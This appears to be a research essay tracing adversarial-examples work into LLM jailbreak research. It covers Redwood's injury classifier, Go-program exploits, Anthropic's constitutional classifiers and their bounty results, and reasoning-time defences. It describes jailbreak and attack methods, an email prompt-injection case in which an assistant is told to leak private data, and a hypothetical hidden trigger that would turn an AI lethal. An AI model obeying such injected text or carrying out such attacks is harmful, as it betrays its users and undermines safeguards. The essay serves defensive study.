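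He wanted a model that never produces an output a capable overseer would recognise as catastrophic, which is a narrower aim than eliminating errors. He was most concerned about failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm. He proposed three approaches, which were adversarial training, formal verification and looking inside the model. His examples of adversarial training were two papers co-written by Goodfellow.

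Christiano also explained why adversarial training might fall short. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds of searching to find the Nth failure. A million seconds of testing then turns up about 20 failures. If use after deployment amounts to a thousand times as much testing, it will turn up about 10 more. Longer testing gives quickly diminishing returns, so he suggested making the adversary's job easier.

Goodfellow and Christiano worked together on this problem later that year in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which Catherine Olsson also co-wrote. The paper proposed a contest that did not restrict attacks to a norm ball. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get the complete model and could send it any picture that human judges unanimously agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A single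 confident mistake would break the defence. The first defence to last 90 days would win half the prize pool.

A model could abstain on every attack, but it had to classify at least 80% of a set of clean pictures correctly, so it couldn't win by always abstaining. These rules addressed a problem from 2014, when the trained network still assigned high confidence to its mistakes. They also fit Goodfellow's 2017 concern about agents that should defer to people when unsure. The drawback was that people had to judge each attack.

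### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tried this kind of training on text in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) cites Goodfellow's 2014 paper for adversarial training and the contest paper for attacks without a norm ball. In the project, a language model continued a short story by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. An injury that the classifier let through served as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe.

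They trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages, mostly from fan fiction, and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce many more.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score.

The highlighting used the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each word's internal representation, much as the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient with respect to pixels. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier with the new examples.

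Successful attacks took longer to find after the training. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The passages that still got through also seemed somewhat less severe. On 100,033 ordinary passages, however, the training brought no measurable gain. The classifiers from before and after adversarial training each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious passages. The low miss rate came largely from a very strict cut-off, which blocked anything with an injury score above about 0.2%. It also rejected around a quarter of harmless passages, but the story generator could try again, so the stories were hardly any worse. A system that cannot keep retrying might not be able to use such a strict cut-off.

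Four months later, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague had produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through.

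Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot signs of the contractors' style. If so, the doubled attack time is weak evidence of robustness to attacks in a different style. He didn't conclude that adversarial training cannot work, because the experiment had problems that a better one could fix. The classifier was small, the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the team had retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. He also thought the task was a poor model of the real danger, because this classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas the catastrophes that most worried the team would require a highly capable system.

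### Patching a Go program

Go programs offer a parallel case in which the rules decide who won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded. Researchers had found that KataGo, a leading Go program, could lose to a strategy built around circular groups of stones. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions that showed this attack as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

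In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new attackers against the patched program. One of them won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, with KataGo examining 512 positions per move. It exploited a position in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones, rather than using a circular group. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched much further ahead, but a human expert could learn to carry out the attacks.

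### Attacking the model from the inside

Where searching the inputs is hopeless, Christiano's idea was to let the adversary in training submit a "pseudo-input", a description of a situation in which the model would behave badly, without having to construct the actual input. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of informal notes on his work, gives the example of an AI system programmed to kill everyone if it receives the solution to a certain hard puzzle. An adversary that cannot solve the puzzle will never trigger the behaviour, but it should still get credit for pointing out the rule.

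Latent adversarial training follows a similar logic. It perturbs the network's internal activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, so it doesn't need to find the words or pixels that would cause the same changes. The basic technique dates back to the beginning of adversarial training, when Szegedy's group reported that perturbing hidden layers improved accuracy on ordinary data more than perturbing the input did. Goodfellow and colleagues had less success in 2014. When activations had no upper limit, they grew until the perturbation was tiny by comparison. Rotating the activations avoided this, but helped less than perturbing the input.

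Perturbing activations can also waste a network's capacity, because the network may learn to handle states that no input could ever cause. Attacking real inputs avoids this problem. Adversarial training on either inputs or activations can leave hidden behaviour in place if the attackers never find what triggers it.

### What is partial robustness worth?

Nobody can search every input, and an attacker needs only one that works. The usual reply is that fewer failures still mean less risk. The strength of that reply depends on what causes the failures and whether anyone can recover from them.

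If a system fails accidentally with probability p on each use, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million and a million uses, that is about 63%, and halving p lowers it to 39%. With ten million uses, halving p only lowers the chance from nearly 100% to 99.3%. Halving p still halves the expected damage when each failure does limited harm, but if the first failure is irreversible, it makes little difference until failures are already very rare relative to the number of uses.

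Goodfellow pointed out in his lecture that a deliberate attacker can search for one input that a model gets wrong, then send it over and over. Redwood's training delayed such an attacker by about 13 minutes when the attacker had the tool. Goodfellow suggested judging models by more than their error rate, for example by whether their mistakes are hard to find, are made with low confidence or fail to transfer to other models. A model with some randomness might also avoid repeating a mistake on the same input.

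Goodfellow proposed weighing robustness against accuracy on clean inputs by estimating how often attacks will occur. By his figures, logit pairing was worth the loss in clean accuracy if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. The method is sensible, but Engstrom and colleagues' attack soon cast doubt on the figure he had used for accuracy under attack. A developer who relies on an inflated figure may deploy a system where an undefended one would have seemed too risky, so partial robustness could increase the danger.

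If a company can notice an attack, block the attacker and retrain the model, as Dai and colleagues recommend, then slowing attacks down gives it a better chance of responding before much harm is done. This is a good reason to use adversarial training in spam filters and many other products, but a weaker one for the systems Christiano had in mind, where the first serious failure might leave nobody able to retrain anything.

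## What did research on jailbreaks take from this work?

Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the forbidden output anyway. It fits the definition of an adversarial example that Goodfellow and his co-authors gave in 2017, because someone has designed it to make the model err. Research on jailbreaks took its basic question and much of its caution from the earlier work on images, although jailbreak papers often cite Goodfellow only as a co-author, or not at all.

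### From pixels to words

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues explicitly connected jailbreaks to adversarial examples in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They asked whether a harmless model stays harmless when a user searches for the worst possible input, and called this property "adversarial alignment". They credit the discovery of adversarial examples to Biggio's group and to the 2013 paper Goodfellow wrote with Szegedy, but they cite none of the papers Goodfellow led.

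An image attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a text attack has to replace whole words or word fragments. The automated text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with some safety training. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test problems for an older model, GPT-2, and confirmed by brute force that each one had a solution. The better attack solved only 11% of them. Its failures against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence of robustness, just as a failed attack is poor evidence that a defence works when the defence hides its gradient.

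Some chatbots also accept pictures, so the researchers could alter pixels again, and these attacks succeeded every time. Carlini and colleagues guessed that better text attacks would eventually work too. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues wrote in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that people knew of jailbreaks for all the top models.

The norm ball, which limits how much an attacker may change an image, has no natural counterpart for text. The limit keeps the image's correct label the same, but a developer wants a chatbot to withhold the recipe for a nerve agent whatever the user types, so there is no reason to restrict what an attacker may type. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast, and cites Goodfellow's 2014 paper when explaining how the norm ball let researchers compare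 methods.

Jailbreaks also differ in the attacker's goal. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow distinguished attackers who want any mistake from those who want a particular one, such as an intruder who needs a face recognition system to identify him as someone with access. A jailbreaker usually wants particular information, but countless wordings would supply it, so the attacker can't just raise the probability of one label. Researchers also need more than a count of wrong labels to measure success. Someone has to read the answer and judge whether it would help a person do harm, which is hard without expertise.

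### Why the defender is at a disadvantage

Goodfellow's lecture also explained that attackers kept winning because they could adapt to a defense that was already in place. He called this case "extremely difficult" and the "main reason this topic is unsolved". When the attacker has to move first, the model's developer can train on the attack and usually wins. For example, websites try to keep out automated programs with text CAPTCHAs, which are images of distorted letters, but they have to show the distortions first, and programs have been able to read them since 2013.

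After a company releases a chatbot, attackers can adapt to its defenses. In a 2025 study, Zaremba and colleagues compare this to "whack-a-mole", because developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones. Adversarial training needs a description of what attackers may do, and nobody can write one in advance for jailbreaks. The study cites Mądry and colleagues for adversarial training and doesn't cite Goodfellow, although Zaremba co-wrote the 2013 paper with him.

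Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, then argued that a frozen model is a "sitting duck" for an attacker who finds one mistake and reuses it. If a classifier errs on a fraction r of ordinary inputs, finding an error takes about 1/r tries. If the attacker then repeats it, the error rate over m inputs becomes:

(m − 1/r) / m

With r at 2% and m at 10,000, the search takes about 50 tries and the error rate is about 99.5%. To keep the error rate to 5%, the classifier could get only about one ordinary input in 10,000 wrong. Even then, if r is above zero, the error rate will exceed 5% once the model has been in service long enough.

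Goodfellow came to think that the randomness he had suggested in 2018 wouldn't be enough on its own. If the model's most likely answer to some input is wrong, an attacker can keep sending that input and succeed more than half the time.

He therefore proposed models that keep changing as they make predictions. His simplest example remembers every input and declines to answer if it sees the same one again, so an attacker can't repeat a successful input. He didn't think this was practical, because an attacker could vary the input slightly, and a spam filter might refuse an honest user whose email matched one already submitted by someone else. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect many different mistakes in advance and use each one once. He expected a real defence to combine changing models with other measures, such as limits on how many queries a user may send.

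Jailbreaks make this problem harder because attackers often reuse a strategy instead of a fixed text. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in some field, so a defense that only remembers exact inputs wouldn't stop it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Developers do now change their defences after release, but by retraining and replacing them from time to time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, designed to be revised in this way. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses the list to generate many examples for training two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway. When a new threat emerges, the developers can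 edit the rules and generate new examples.

Sharma and colleagues also recommend "rapid response", or patching jailbreaks as they come to light. They don't cite Goodfellow, so this is a parallel with his agenda rather than a documented influence. Their approach also differs from his because the classifiers stay fixed between updates, so a new jailbreak works until somebody notices it.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The most successful tester got fully detailed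 answers to six questions across all their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. An improved version, set up to block information on chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model and cost 23.7% more to run. It cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. However, the human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this version.

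Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing broke the original design. Some attacks got through because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation. The new system checks the prompt and the answer together. To save money, it first applies a probe, a simple linear calculation on the protected model's internal activations. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two results to make a decision. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more robust than either alone.

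Anthropic ran a bounty programme for each stage of the redesign. A serious jailbreak here means one that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
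| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of their jailbreaks got it to answer all eight questions. The fall in cost is clearly large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on so few discoveries. At the rate for the oldest design, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would still find one or none by luck about 12% of the time. The result also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

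Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find a way around defences that once worked. To support this, they cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Goodfellow co-wrote as a guide to testing defences.

Imperfect protection against jailbreaks can still be very useful, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps. In a rough model by Sharma and colleagues, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would remove most of this protection, since a strategy that works on one step would probably work on the others. This is a good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks and tolerate some smaller failures.

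### Giving the model time to think

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried a defence that doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. They let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, use more computing power to reason before answering, with no adversarial training for the tasks in the study. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem with misleading instructions inserted, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Unlike adversarial training on images, extra reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance.

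Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11 attempts to find a working attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. The extra reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed but didn't prevent attacks.

More reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information when an automated attacker could reword them. The reworded requests often asked for something with legitimate uses, and it was unclear whether answering them broke OpenAI's rules. More reasoning can't resolve that uncertainty if the developers haven't decided which answers are allowed.

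Later studies qualified the result. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but also that extra reasoning consistently made models less robust when the reasoning steps were visible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance from adversarial training. Longer reasoning therefore looks more like a supplement to adversarial training than a substitute.

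### Can anyone measure the progress?

Rando and colleagues doubt that the field can tell how well its defences work. Researchers spent a decade on small perturbations to images without solving the problem, then moved on to language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and measure. Automated attacks on image classifiers could find something close to the worst input, but skilled people are still better than automated attacks at breaking language models. A defence that resists the automated attacks may therefore look much safer than it is.

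Grading adds more error. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. A defence that relies on a filter resembling the judge can score almost perfectly because both miss the same harmful answers. Grading errors can also make a defence look worse than it is. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, many of the highest-scoring reports earned points with very long answers or harmless rewordings of the question, so their scores probably overstated how much useful help the testers had obtained.

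Companies also update their models without saying so, so outsiders can't repeat an experiment on the same system. The changing models Goodfellow proposed would make this worse. He recognised the difficulty in 2019, when he wrote that developers can check a frozen model before they deploy it, but that nobody could yet verify in advance that a model would stay reliable as it was continually updated.

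Rando and colleagues want researchers seeking scientific understanding to return to small, well-defined problems. Goodfellow had valued the norm ball for the same reason, calling it the field's "drosophila", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple to work with. Rando and colleagues discuss the reply that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally taken on real threats. That seems a fair defence of the subject, but it doesn't make the measurements any better. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. Anthropic's bounty results are some evidence against this, at least for weapons questions, because people were paid to search for jailbreaks.

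### Misuse or misalignment?

Jailbreaks may have little to do with alignment, because a jailbroken chatbot does what its user asks and the harm comes from the user's aims. Anthropic's classifiers fit this view. They guard a model without changing how it was trained, so their success is little evidence of how the model would behave without them.

The opposing view is that jailbreaks show how shallow trained behaviour is. Carlini and colleagues observed that a model which had begun a harmful answer would continue without further manipulation, as though training had mainly taught it not to start. Sharma and colleagues tried to train harmful behaviour away using successful attacks, but the training did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to settings such as code. On a sample of prompts from their testers, harmlessness training cut the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while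 adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The testers had written these prompts to get past safeguards, so the small drop understates the effect of training on ordinary requests. Still, if refusals generalise this narrowly, so might other behaviour that developers train in the same way, such as honesty.

The misuse view is also harder to defend when the attacker isn't the user. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads someone's email and finds a message in which a stranger tells it to leak private data. If the assistant obeys, it is no longer doing what its user intends, which is an alignment failure even though the user did nothing wrong.

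Jailbreaks are good evidence that trained refusals cover only some inputs, but much weaker evidence about a model's own aims, because a model with no aims could fail in the same way. They would bear more directly on alignment if models reached such inputs without an attacker, as language models can when they train against a flawed reward model. Whether a failure requires an attacker may matter less for systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. Carlini and colleagues point out that if such systems are possible, an attack that made one misaligned even once would be devastating.
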